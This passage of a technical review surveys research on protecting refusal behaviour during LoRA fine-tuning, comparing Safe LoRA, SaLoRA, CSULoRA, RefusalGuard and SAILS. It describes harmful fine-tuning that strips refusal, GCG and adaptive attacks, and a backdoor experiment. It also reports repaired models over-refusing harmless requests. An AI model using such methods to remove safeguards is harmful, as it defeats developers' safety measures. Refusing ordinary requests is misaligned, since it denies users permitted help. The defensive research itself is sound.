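where Q_V and Q_W hold the two sets and k_V and k_W are how many directions each contains.

Suppose each set has 40 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The product of the two matrices has 40 × 40 = 1,600 entries, each the cosine similarity of one pair of directions. For random directions the average squared cosine is 1/4096, so the 1,600 squares add up to about 0.39. Dividing by 40 gives a chance overlap of about 0.0098. In general, the chance overlap is the larger of k_V and k_W divided by the dimension of the space. If one set had 400 directions instead of 40, the chance overlap would be about 0.098. An overlap of 0.1 would then be about what chance predicts, whereas with 40 directions in each set it would be about ten times the chance level.

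Every pair of updates overlapped by more than chance. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most in the aligned models, while the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most in the models trained on safe answers. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because they push safety in opposite directions. Ponkshe and colleagues got consistent results layer by layer, and also with a model whose safety training used DPO.

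Shared training conditions might explain some of this. The researchers produced both the mathematics and harmful updates by fine-tuning the same aligned model, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer training of the base model. The second candidate trains a base model on safe answers, which probably also teaches it to answer questions as an assistant. Mou and colleagues isolated refusal better than either candidate does, because they trained refusal into a model that was already helpful.

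#### Activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the activations from 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts, so harmful prompts had no main subspace of their own.

A model can still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when both occupy the same subspace, just as a line can separate two clouds of points that lie in the same plane and so have an overlap of 1. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with linear classifiers, using AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The classifiers separated the prompts well for three aligned models (0.946 to 0.976) and nearly as well for the base models from which these were made (0.907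 to 0.944). Most of the ability to recognise harmful requests therefore comes from pre-training, and a model can recognise them without refusing.

### Two different comparisons

Mou and colleagues' result and Ponkshe and colleagues' result can both be true. Suppose a matrix takes in three numbers and responds mainly to the first, so its main read direction is (1, 0, 0). Refusal training and mathematics training could each add an update that reads (0, 1, 0).

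The refusal update is completely separate from the original matrix by Mou and colleagues' measure (a similarity of 0), but it overlaps completely with the mathematics update by Ponkshe and colleagues' measure (an overlap of 1). Adding the refusal update doesn't change the response to the first number. But a developer who later deletes the second direction to remove refusal will also delete the mathematics training.

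Low interference with existing abilities therefore doesn't show that a subspace belongs to safety alone. Mou and colleagues' finance and programming adapters don't show this either, because the researchers compared each adapter with the original weights rather than with the safety adapter. They also compared read directions, while Ponkshe and colleagues' formulas use write directions, which are on the opposite side of the matrix.

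A direct test would be to train a refusal adapter and several task adapters on the same chat model and measure how much their write directions overlap. These directions come from B, which starts at zero, so any overlap would have to come from training. Read directions would be less suitable because two adapters that start from the same random A would overlap before training.

### Using a subspace to protect safety

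If safety has its own subspace, protecting that subspace should keep a model safe during later training with little loss of performance on the new task. Four methods take this approach, but they differ in what they do with the subspace.

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects an adapter after training. It builds a subspace from the difference between aligned and base weights, as Ponkshe and colleagues did for their first candidate. In layers selected by a threshold, it projects the adapter's update onto this subspace, which removes the part of the update outside it. The developer needs the base model, which isn't always available.

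SaLoRA acts during training and keeps the adapter out of its subspace. Li and colleagues ran about 300 harmful requests, paired with safe answers, through the model and recorded the output of each matrix. They took the 32 main directions of these outputs as the columns of U and placed a fixed matrix after the adapter:

$$C = I-UU^{\top},\qquad \Delta W = CBA$$

C removes any part of the adapter's output that lies along the 32 protected directions, whatever A and B learn. SaLoRA also starts A and B from values suited to the new task instead of the usual random numbers and zeros, because the fixed matrix C made training harder.

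After the Alpaca training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 3.5% of requests with SaLoRA, compared with 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 23.7% with plain LoRA. In a second experiment, on commonsense reasoning, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy with a harmful rate of 0%, while plain LoRA averaged 59.2% with a harmful rate of 7.8%, so the extra safety didn't reduce accuracy on the new task. The protected directions and the safety test both came from AdvBench, though from different requests, so the test may have been easier than one with unfamiliar kinds of harm.

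SaLoRA lowered Mistral-7B's harmful rate from 47.8% before fine-tuning to 31.7% after it. Preserving the original safety features doesn't explain this drop, because it could at best have kept the rate at 47.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened other features and left the safety ones relatively stronger.

#### Graded shrinkage

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, also correct a finished adapter using the difference between aligned and base weights, but less abruptly than Safe LoRA. They divide each update into four blocks. The first reads from and writes to the alignment subspace, two more are inside it on only one side, and the last is outside on both. The first block stays as it is. Each of the others is multiplied by

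$$\gamma_b=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_b},\qquad \lambda_b=\frac{E_b}{E_{\text{in}}+0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

where E_b is the energy of the block, E_in is the energy of the first block, and E_total is the energy of the whole update. A block that is large compared with the first one therefore shrinks most.

Suppose the first block has 10% of the energy, the two mixed blocks have 20% each, and the outside block has 50%. The denominator is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so λ is 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33 for each mixed block and 0.50 / 0.15 = 3.33 for the outside block. The mixed blocks shrink to 43% of their size and the outside block to 23%. The whole update keeps about a fifth of its energy, or 45% of its size. The correction can therefore weaken an adapter considerably, even though it doesn't discard any block.

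Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on adapters trained with 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. The table shows average scores on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and attack success rates on AdvBench, all as percentages. RESTA restores safety by adding a separate safety vector to the weights.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, task | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, task | Gemma-3-4B, attack success |
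|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.57 | 2.69 | 76.50 | 2.50 |
| LoRA | 82.96 | 60.58 | 84.42 | 48.85 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89 | 62.12 | 85.06 | 4.04 |
| SaLoRA | 81.59 | 40.58 | 85.00 | 54.62 |
| RESTA | 66.47 | 5.19 | 63.57 | 6.54 |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73 | 85.78 | 1.35 |

CSULoRA was the safest on both models. On Llama it kept 60% of the improvement in instruction-following, and on Gemma it scored slightly higher than plain LoRA. The apparent gain in safety over the original models is too small to matter. On Llama, 9 of the 520 AdvBench requests succeeded as attacks, compared with 14 for the original model.

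The other methods were inconsistent across the two models. Safe LoRA nearly solved the problem on Gemma but had no effect on Llama, while SaLoRA helped on Llama but not on Gemma. SaLoRA did much worse here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because this training set included harmful answers. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also used only 64 safety examples for it, compared with about 300 in the original work.

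These results come from one training run per method. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, so any answer containing the words "language model" counted as a refusal. They acknowledge that their subspace may be noisy or entangled with other learning.

#### Protecting activations

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect directions in the activations rather than the weights. Their method isn't LoRA. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small modules that edit the residual stream directly. They first find a few directions that mediate refusal in the original model, then train with

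$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde h-h)\rVert^2$$

averaged over the edited tokens and added up over layers. Here h is the activation before the edit, h̃ is the activation after it, and P_ref keeps the part of the change along the refusal directions. A larger λ makes changes in those directions more costly, while other directions carry no penalty.

As a harsh test, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned each model on just ten harmful examples. Attack success on three sets of harmful requests rose to between 67.5% and 75% with plain LoRA, but stayed between 0.85% and 3% with RefusalGuard. GSM8K accuracy was lower with RefusalGuard than with LoRA, at 60.4% versus 70.5% for Gemma-2-9B and 67.0% versus 76.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

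The mathematics scores are hard to interpret because the table omits the original models' scores. Training on ten harmful examples doesn't teach mathematics, so LoRA is unlikely to have scored higher than RefusalGuard by improving the models. RefusalGuard may instead have made them worse at mathematics, which would be surprising for a method meant to leave all other directions free.

The same table also has a column that appears to give the share of answers scored 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. For RefusalGuard, the values range from 21% to 35%, far above the attack success rate. If that reading is correct, the model may have stated a refusal but still given harmful content, or the harmfulness judge may have been unreliable. Either way, the attack success rate alone would make RefusalGuard look safer than the evidence supports.

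### Safety scores need other checks

RESTA's safety score can mislead in another way, because it doesn't measure lost capability. On Llama, RESTA reduced the attack success rate from LoRA's 60.58% to 5.19%, but its instruction-following score was 7 points below that of the model before any fine-tuning. It had therefore removed all of the useful training and some existing ability as well. Discarding the adapter would have given a safer and more capable model.

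Over-refusal also needs its own test. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of repairing models after harmful fine-tuning. One repair restored refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of harmless requests.

Their results also show that a model can give a harmless answer without refusing. In about 91,000 answers to harmful requests, a search for refusal phrases and the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B gave conflicting results more than 9,600 times. In 92% of those cases, the search found no refusal phrase but the classifier labelled the answer safe. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack would overstate the harm in these cases. Reporting both measures, along with over-refusal and task scores, would catch most of these errors.

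### Damage that moves to other layers

A developer who can't isolate a safety subspace might try to protect whole layers. Lee and colleagues tested this on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on harmful answers until it stopped refusing. They then ran the original and damaged models on the same text and copied the original's activations into the damaged model, one layer at a time. Copying at an early layer did little, but refusals returned quite suddenly at a certain depth, which was layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

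Freezing the layers up to that depth did not protect refusal. In Llama, they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples, so only the later layers could change. Afterwards the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, down from 92 to 96% before training. The depth at which copying restored refusal had moved to layer 27 or 28. Freezing also failed on the other five models, which refused at most 4% of harmful requests.

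Training could therefore also remove refusal in layers other than those where copying could restore it. The same may be true of directions, since protecting the ones that carry refusal in the original model doesn't prevent training from suppressing it in another way.

Freezing still helped. In all six models, Llama-Guard classified fewer answers as harmful than after the same training without freezing. With freezing, Llama still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests and learned its new task when 5% of the training examples were harmful. When 15% were harmful, it refused between 8 and 14%.

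The training set in this experiment was 5% harmful, which meant five examples out of 100. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' training set was also 5% harmful, but it contained 1,000 harmful examples. Freezing might not work against that many, even at the same percentage.

### Isolating safety or shrinking the update

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA favour the part of the update that lies inside their subspace, while SaLoRA and RefusalGuard keep the update out of theirs. These opposite approaches are compatible because the first two methods build the subspace from weight differences, and the other two build it from activations that occur with harmful requests. Still, both approaches restrict the update, and that may matter more than the choice of subspace.

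Projecting an update onto a subspace shrinks it unless it already lies entirely inside that subspace. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, projecting onto a quarter of the directions preserved about a quarter of the update's energy, which roughly halves its size. A developer could halve it more simply by halving α. To show that a projection isolates safety, researchers need to compare the projected update with one shrunk to the same size without regard to direction.

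Lee and colleagues compared a projection like Safe LoRA's with equal shrinkage on Llama-3.1-8B. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the projection restored refusal better than equal shrinkage did, so its directions carried some useful information about safety. It did no better than equal shrinkage against two attackers who had adapted their training to get around a repair, which suggests that the subspace didn't contain everything that training could use to remove refusal.

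Their other repair removed the two largest SVD components of the harmful update itself. This restored refusal to between 76 and 100% in four models when the harmful training was short and changed only the attention matrices. The repair was much less effective after longer training. On Llama, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after three passes through the data but only 35% after eight. Training adapters on the MLP matrices as well lowered the recovery to 74%. The training recipe, as well as the behaviour, therefore affects how concentrated the harm is in a few directions.

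Marchenko Breneur and colleagues didn't compare CSULoRA with shrinking the whole adapter equally. Their Llama results could also be explained by a weaker adapter, which keeps some of the new skill and loses most of the harm. The Gemma results fit this explanation less well because the task score didn't fall. Multiplying each adapter by a single number, chosen to match CSULoRA's reduction in size, would show how much of the benefit comes from the subspace.

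SaLoRA is the hardest of the four to explain as shrinkage. Its fixed matrix removes 32 directions out of thousands, and A and B train with that matrix in place, so they can grow as large as the task requires in the remaining directions. Its success on harmless data is the best sign that protecting particular directions can help. But SaLoRA also changes the adapter's starting values, and Li and colleagues don't compare it with a version that protects 32 random directions. If that version kept models equally safe, the benefit would have to come from the new starting values or some other effect of the constraint on training.

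## Building an adapter from interpretable features

SaLoRA and the other protective methods take their directions from weight differences or activations, and nobody can tell which concept each direction represents. Sparse autoencoder features at least come with labels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used these features to build the adapter itself in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. Their method, SAILS, sets the starting value of B from features that differ between safe and unsafe answers, then trains the adapter in the usual way. They presented it at ACL, a peer-reviewed conference, in July 2026.

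Models appear to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions of different concepts overlap, which Wang and colleagues call semantic entanglement. An ordinary adapter starts from random numbers, and training has to find directions for refusal among the overlapping ones. They argue that training often settles on a poor set, and nobody can say what the directions in even a good set represent. The method uses SAE features instead because, if each one stands for a single concept, a developer can pick out those that matter for safety.

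### From features to a starting point

SAILS has five steps:

1. Run safe and unsafe answers through the model and record how strongly each SAE feature responds.
2. Keep the features whose average strength differs most between the two sets, and look up their decoder directions. A feature's decoder direction is the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and keep enough of them to cover 80% of the variance. Wang and colleagues report that this takes about 16, so they use rank 16.
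4. Apply QR decomposition, which turns a set of vectors into directions of length 1 at right angles.
5. Set B to 0.1 times these directions and A to random numbers, then train both.

The score in step 2 is

$$\Delta_i=\bigl|\,\text{mean}_{\text{safe}}(a_i)-\text{mean}_{\text{unsafe}}(a_i)\,\bigr|$$

where a_i is the strength of feature i. The bars remove the sign, so a feature that is stronger on unsafe answers counts as much as one that is stronger on safe ones. Step 4 adds little, because PCA already gives directions at right angles. It mainly supplies the rest of the space, which an optional extra loss needs.

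Ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero, so training can't update A until B has changed. SAILS's initialization lets training update A from the first step, a difference unrelated to safety, and the model starts with small random changes along the chosen directions.

Wang and colleagues list the share of features kept as 30%, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. If they mean 30% of the SAE's 16,384 features, they kept about 4,900 directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. It would be surprising if 16 directions covered 80% of the variance of so many.

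Wang and colleagues also list the attention output projection as the only adapted matrix, in five layers of Gemma-2-9B. This is sensible because the matrix writes directly to the residual stream, where the decoder directions apply. But rank-16 adapters on it would have about 0.6 million trainable parameters, less than 0.01% of the model, whereas they report 0.19%. Their figure matches Prasanth K's count for rank-16 adapters on all four attention matrices in every layer of the same model. If they did adapt the query, key and value matrices, SAE directions would be meaningless as outputs of those matrices.

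The optional loss is meant to keep the model inside the safety subspace during training:

$$L_{\text{sub}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\ell\in T}\lVert P_{\text{orth}}\,h_\ell\rVert^2$$

T is the set of adapted layers, h is the activation, and P_orth keeps the part of h outside the subspace. As written, the loss penalises everything the model represents outside the subspace's 16 directions, including grammar and subject matter. RefusalGuard's similar loss penalised only changes to the activation.

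### Results on three models

Wang and colleagues started with base models, which had no chat or safety training. They trained them on 11,532 conversations in which people had tried and failed to get harmful answers from a model, plus 2,883 ordinary instructions. Another model, Kimi K2, scored the answers from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 1 and 2 counted as safe.

The table shows the share of safe answers on held-out conversations of the same kind, and the average harmfulness score on HEx-PHI, a separate set of 330 harmful instructions. The GCG column gives the success rate of an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. Ability is average accuracy on multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge. The last row for each model is the developer's chat version, trained with reinforcement learning from human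 feedback.

| Model | Training | Safe answers (%) | HEx-PHI score | GCG success (%) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | none | 52.8 | 3.63 | 32.6 | 0.431 |
| | full | 89.2 | 1.39 | 21.6 | 0.321 |
| | LoRA | 87.6 | 1.46 | 24.7 | 0.362 |
| | SAILS | 96.8 | 1.08 | 15.7 | 0.366 |
| | developer's | 94.6 | 1.02 | 15.1 | 0.495 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 57.6 | 3.95 | 34.0 | 0.411 |
| | full | 92.2 | 1.24 | 19.7 | 0.313 |
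| | LoRA | 92.4 | 1.54 | 20.3 | 0.350 |
| | SAILS | 99.6 | 1.01 | 13.1 | 0.404 |
| | developer's | 98.2 | 1.00 | 13.0 | 0.570 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 62.0 | 4.09 | 31.1 | 0.674 |
| | full | 92.8 | 1.16 | 19.2 | 0.339 |
| | LoRA | 92.0 | 1.27 | 20.9 | 0.652 |
| | SAILS | 99.2 | 1.03 | 14.0 | 0.670 |
| | developer's | 97.8 | 1.16 | 14.7 | 0.685 |

SAILS was safer than LoRA and full fine-tuning on every measure and every model. The percentages of safe answers are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test prompts. If so, Gemma-2-9B gave 2 unsafe answers with SAILS, 38 with LoRA and 39 with full fine-tuning, a gap much too large to come from the choice of prompts. Five judge models, including Kimi K2, also broadly agreed in ranking the same answers. The table gives only one figure per method, without the spread over repeated runs.

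The ability scores are less useful. Guessing on these tests would give about 0.35, and most of the Gemma scores are close to that. The untrained 9B model scored below the 2B one, so something was probably wrong with the Gemma tests. The Llama scores look normal and show that SAILS preserved ability. Full fine-tuning lowered the Llama scores to the level of guessing, so it is a poor baseline for SAILS. Wang and colleagues ran full fine-tuning at ten times the learning rate that Mou and colleagues had used.

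SAILS also reduced over-refusal on Gemma-2-2B, the only model tested for it. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, the model refused 31.6% before training, 50.0% with LoRA and 23.6% with SAILS. On the harmful prompts, it refused 87.0% with LoRA and 93.0% with SAILS. This is some of the best evidence for the method, because simply making the model more cautious would have raised refusals on both sets of prompts.

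However, the safety scores may count incoherent answers as well as refusals. Wang and colleagues print five SAILS answers to harmful requests, and only one is a clear refusal. Asked about smuggling drugs, the model replied "Who is your favorite superhero?" and then said that it didn't understand. A judge looking for harm would rate that answer as safe, even though it is incoherent. Counting incoherent answers separately would show how much of the 99.6% consists of real refusals.

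### The claim that LoRA underperforms

Wang and colleagues start from the claim that LoRA "consistently underperforms" full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on safety. Their table supports only a mild version of the claim about full fine-tuning. On the held-out conversations, LoRA and full fine-tuning were within 1.6 points of each other, and LoRA was slightly ahead on Gemma-2-9B. Full fine-tuning did better on HEx-PHI for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.30 on the five-point scale, and against GCG, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. So LoRA refusals transferred a little less well to unfamiliar requests, at least in this comparison with fully fine-tuned models that had lost much of their ability.

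The sources that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) cite don't support the claim either. An earlier version of their paper cited Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who found LoRA about as safe as full fine-tuning. The ACL version instead cites Shuttleworth and colleagues, who didn't test refusal. Mou and colleagues' results on disguised requests would have been better support, since LoRA left their Qwen model less safe than full fine-tuning did.

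LoRA trailed the developers' chat versions more clearly, by about 6 to 7 points. But those models had far more training of every kind, so the gap doesn't show that low rank or entanglement caused it.

### What produces the improvement

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of SAILS separately on Gemma-2-2B. Starting B from the safety directions raised the share of safe answers from 87.6% to 96.8%. The extra loss alone raised it to 90.4%, and the two together gave 95.2%, so they left the loss out of the main experiments. The starting point clearly matters, but this test doesn't show whether the gain comes from its safety content.

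The layer tests give a reason to doubt that the content of the subspace is decisive. Wang and colleagues plotted the SAE activations of safe and unsafe answers and saw little separation in layers 0 to 6, and nearly complete separation in layers 15 to 23. If the content were decisive, an adapter built from layer 5 should do badly, but it gave 95.4% safe answers, the same as layer 15 and close to layer 20 (96.2%). Layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 together gave 96.8%, and all 26 layers gave 92.4%. However, a plot of two dimensions can hide separation in the others, so layer 5 may contain more information about safety than the plot suggests.

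A simpler explanation is that a non-zero B helps the adapter learn faster. Two existing methods, PiSSA and O-LoRA, partly test this because they also start with a non-zero B but take it from the model's own weights. On Gemma-2-2B they reached 90.2% and 91.0%, a few points above plain LoRA. On Gemma-2-9B both did worse than plain LoRA, so a non-zero start can't be the whole explanation. A closer control would start B from random orthogonal directions with the same scale of 0.1. Choosing SAE features at random would also test the selection step.

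Part of SAILS's lead could also come from the learning rate. Wang and colleagues trained every adapter at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is five times their rate for full fine-tuning but half what Thinking Machines' factor of ten would give. If this shared rate is too low, a method that learns faster at the start will look better. Nobody has yet tuned the rate for both methods, as *Learning Rate Matters* did for other variants of LoRA.

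Wang and colleagues' test of how rank affects safety is unreliable. They report that the share of safe answers rose from 86.2% at rank 1 to 96.8% at rank 16, then fell to 92.4% at rank 32. No answer can be both safe and high-risk (a score of 5), yet the two reported shares add up to 102.7% at rank 4 and 100.8% at rank 8. At rank 32, the reported 6.6% share of high-risk answers would make the average score at least 1.26, but the reported average is 1.18. These results are therefore weak evidence against Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that rank 1 can be enough.

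### What the theorems prove

Wang and colleagues support the diagnosis with a mathematical model of activations:

$$h = Ws + \text{noise}$$

Each entry of s is the strength of one concept, and the corresponding column of W is that concept's direction. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the columns can't all be orthogonal. Under the model's assumptions, r concepts differ in average strength between safe and unsafe answers, and the rest have exactly the same average in both. The directions of those r concepts span the safety subspace S, and the task is to recover it. The error of an estimate Ŝ is the size of P_Ŝ − P_S, where P_Ŝ and P_S are the matrices that project onto Ŝ and S.

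The method without an SAE subtracts the average activation on unsafe answers from the average on safe ones and uses the resulting vector as its whole estimate. The unrelated concepts cancel, so the vector lies inside S. The squared error is then

$$\lVert P_{\hat S}-P_S\rVert^2 = 1 + r - 2\cdot 1 = r-1$$

The first 1 is the dimension of the estimate, r is the dimension of S, and the last 1 measures their overlap. The error is therefore √(r − 1), no matter how much data the researchers collect.

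With r = 16, the error is 3.87. Any single vector in S would give the same error, because one direction can't span 16 dimensions. This result doesn't depend on entanglement, and would be the same if every concept's direction were orthogonal to all the others.

A method without an SAE can avoid the floor by computing a separate difference of averages for each kind of harm, such as violence or fraud. If the model's assumptions hold for each kind, every such vector lies in S, and 16 independent ones recover S exactly. The theorem doesn't apply to LoRA, because a rank-16 adapter trains its 16 write directions to lower its loss instead of computing them from differences of averages.

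In the ACL version, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound applies only to the single-vector method, which they did not say in the 2025 version. But they still use the theorem to explain why low ranks did badly and why SAILS beat RepBend, a method that trains an adapter with losses based on differences between activations.

Their second theorem gives an upper limit on the error with an SAE:

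$$\lVert P_{\hat S}-P_S\rVert \le \frac{2\sqrt r\,\nu}{\sigma_0-\sqrt r\,\nu}$$

ν is the largest distance between a decoder direction and the true direction of its concept. σ₀ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of true safety directions, which is 1 if they have length 1 and are at right angles, and smaller if they overlap. A good enough SAE makes the error as small as one likes, but the standard is high. With r = 16 and σ₀ = 1, the limit falls below 3.87 only if ν is under about 0.165, which means a cosine similarity above 0.986 with the true direction.

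If two SAEs met that standard for a feature, their versions of it would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more. About a quarter of Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 features had a similarity below 0.7 from one random seed to another. Safety features may be more stable than average, but Wang and colleagues don't measure this. They found that an SAE with about 65,000 features gave less safe results than one with about 16,000 (94.6% against 96.8%). They suggest that the wider SAE splits single concepts over several features, which would break the theorem's assumption of one feature per concept.

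### How much of the adapter remains interpretable

Wang and colleagues claim "built-in interpretability", because each starting direction comes from labelled features. The PCA step already weakens the link between directions and labels, because it mixes the chosen decoder directions. Each column of B is therefore a weighted sum of many features, and the label of any one feature may not describe the column.

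Training further weakens the adapter's link to the interpretable features. Wang and colleagues measured the angle between the subspaces that B spans before and after training. It was 41° for Gemma-2-2B, 44° for Llama and 54° for Gemma-2-9B, the model with the best safety score. A direction that has turned by 54° keeps only about 35% of its squared length in the original subspace. They call this movement beneficial refinement. It may benefit safety, but the final adapter is no longer the one built from the features.

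The extra loss limits the movement, to 10° on Gemma-2-2B, where it also lowers safety by 1.6 points. The figures for the extra loss need confirmation because, for all three models, both the angle and a second measure of distance are a quarter of their values without the loss, to the last printed digit. Independent measurements would rarely produce such an exact ratio every time.

The labels are also uncertain. Language models wrote them for Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, and Wang and colleagues used another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to decide which ones concern safety. They acknowledge that these labels can create an illusion of interpretability. Their five examples include "Moral judgments and ethical considerations" and "Legal considerations and regulations", which are topics rather than decisions to refuse. The examples come from layers 1, 4, 12, 16 and 18, but they list none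 of these layers for the adapters.

#### Turning the features up and down

To check that the features affect behaviour, Wang and colleagues multiplied the strengths of the top 50 features in layer 15 of the untrained Gemma-2-2B by factors between 0 and 2.5 while the model answered harmful requests. The average toxicity score from Perspective API was 0.42 with no change and 0.28 at a factor of 2.5, and factors below 1 raised it above 0.42.

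Effects in both directions are better evidence than labels, but the test has several limitations. Toxicity scores mostly reflect abusive language, so politely worded instructions for a crime can score low, and so can incoherent text. Wang and colleagues found less toxicity at a factor of 0 than at 0.5 and attributed this to incoherent answers. They also found that fluency declined above 2.5, so incoherence might explain some of the improvement just below that. Amplifying 50 random features would show how much. The test also uses the original model's features, so it doesn't establish what the trained adapter does.

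### Other uses of features in 2026

No independent replication of SAILS seems to have appeared by October 2026, but other researchers have tried different ways of using features in training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used them to choose the training data. They identified SAE features that respond more often to harmful prompts than to ordinary instructions, then selected 1,200 prompts one by one, always adding the prompt with the most new features per word. Dividing by length avoided favouring long prompts just because they activate more features. Another 1,200 examples paired alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers.

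They repeated the selection using features that a language model had judged relevant from their labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, a combined score for safety and willingness to answer harmless requests fell from 82.3 to 74.4, mostly because the model refused more harmless requests. On Qwen3.5-9B, it fell only from 87.1 to 85.9. The activation statistics that SAILS also uses were therefore a better guide than the labels. The Qwen result also has a practical advantage, because the SAE had been trained on Llama. SAILS needs an SAE for the model it adapts, and Wang and colleagues estimate that training one takes about 1,000 GPU-hours, compared with about two for SAILS itself.

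*BLOCK-EM* (2026) keeps an SAE frozen during fine-tuning and penalises selected features at one layer to stop narrow training from making the model broadly harmful.

TopKLoRA, the sparse adapter from Masiak and colleagues, is the closest alternative to SAILS because it changes the adapter itself. It needs no SAE and learns its components from the task alone. Its sparsity also removes most of the ambiguity of ordinary LoRA, since equivalent versions of an adapter can differ only in the order and scale of their components. Each component is therefore well defined, and researchers can study it after training. Unlike SAILS, TopKLoRA can't be merged into the weights because it includes a non-linear step.

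TopKLoRA also made it easier to remove one behaviour without damaging another. Masiak and colleagues trained each adapter both to follow instructions and to respond to the backdoor. In Gemma-2-2B with nine adapted layers, switching off the components responsible for the backdoor preserved a median of 98% of the improvement in instruction-following, compared with 28% for ordinary LoRA. With one adapted layer, TopKLoRA preserved 12%, so separating the behaviours depended on having several layers to spread them over.

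Masiak and colleagues didn't try to interpret individual components, and a backdoor with a fixed trigger is much simpler than refusal. SAILS starts from named features, but they can't be traced through training. TopKLoRA does produce distinct components, though without names. A developer could combine the two methods by starting each TopKLoRA component from a single decoder direction, without PCA, and measuring how far each one moves during refusal training. If the components stayed close to their starting directions, the developer could test each label by switching off its component.

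## Adjusting the strength and scope of a safety adapter

Switching off components, as Masiak and colleagues did, gives a developer control over parts of an adapter. A simpler control treats the adapter as one piece and multiplies its whole update by a number g:

$$W' = W + g\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Multiplying the adapter's weight update by a factor g gives the original model at g = 0 and the trained model at g = 1. Other values give models that training did not directly produce. Changing g needs no new data, and a server that keeps the adapter separate from the base weights can use a different g for each request.

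### Why the dial is uneven

The weights change in proportion to g, so halving g halves every entry of the update. For a fixed input, it also halves the vector that an adapted matrix adds to its output. But only the first adapted matrix gets a fixed input. Take two adapted matrices in a row, with updates Δ₁ and Δ₂, and ignore everything between them:

$$(W_2+g\Delta_2)(W_1+g\Delta_1)x = W_2W_1x + g(W_2\Delta_1+\Delta_2W_1)x + g^2\Delta_2\Delta_1x$$

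In the last term, the second adapter acts on the first one's output. This term shrinks to a quarter at g = 0.5 and quadruples at g = 2. Adapters in dozens of layers also produce higher powers of g, and the model's non-linear steps make its response to g even less linear.

The method used to select a model's words can turn a gradual change in probability into an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose that for some harmful request, the log-odds of opening with a refusal rather than with compliance are −3 + 4g, where g is the adapter's strength. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, so 0 means both are equally likely.) The probability of refusing is then 5% at g = 0, 27% at 0.5, 50% at 0.75 and 73% at 1. If the model always picks the likelier opening, it complies at every setting below 0.75 and refuses at every setting above it.

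A single g also applies the same adapter strength to every request. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are −5 + 4g for the programmer's question about killing a process and −6 + 4g for a well-disguised harmful request. The model starts refusing the programmer at g = 1.25 and the disguised request only at g = 1.5, so no value of g makes it answer the first and refuse the second. If the training answers were also curt, raising g makes the model curter too.

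Adjusting an adapter's effects separately would require its parts to have different effects, as the nine rank-1 adapters trained on medical advice may have. Starting from labelled features, as SAILS does, doesn't guarantee this separation.

### Preference against usefulness

Xu and colleagues measured what happens to a model as the multiplier grows. They took questions with two prepared answers, A⁺, which shows the trained behaviour, and A⁻, which doesn't, and computed two quantities:

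$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P(A^+)}{P(A^-)},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{S}{1-S},\qquad S=P(A^+)+P(A^-)$$

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours. Utility measures how likely it is to give either of them instead of, for example, an incoherent or irrelevant answer.

Suppose A⁺ and A⁻ each have a probability of 0.02 in the original model. Preference is then 0 and utility is log(0.04/0.96), or −3.2. If a larger multiplier changes the probabilities to 0.018 for A⁺ and 0.002 for A⁻, preference rises to 2.2 but utility falls to −3.9. The model now strongly favours A⁺ over A⁻, although A⁺ has become slightly less likely.

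Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on a personality questionnaire, questions about seeking power, and ten other concepts. They trained low-rank adapters, ordinary weight updates and steering vectors, then varied the multiplier on each. All three produced similar curves, in which preference rose roughly in a straight line at first, then departed from that line and flattened out. Utility was highest when the multiplier was near zero and fell as it grew in either direction. A developer therefore has reason to look for the smallest multiplier that gives enough refusals.

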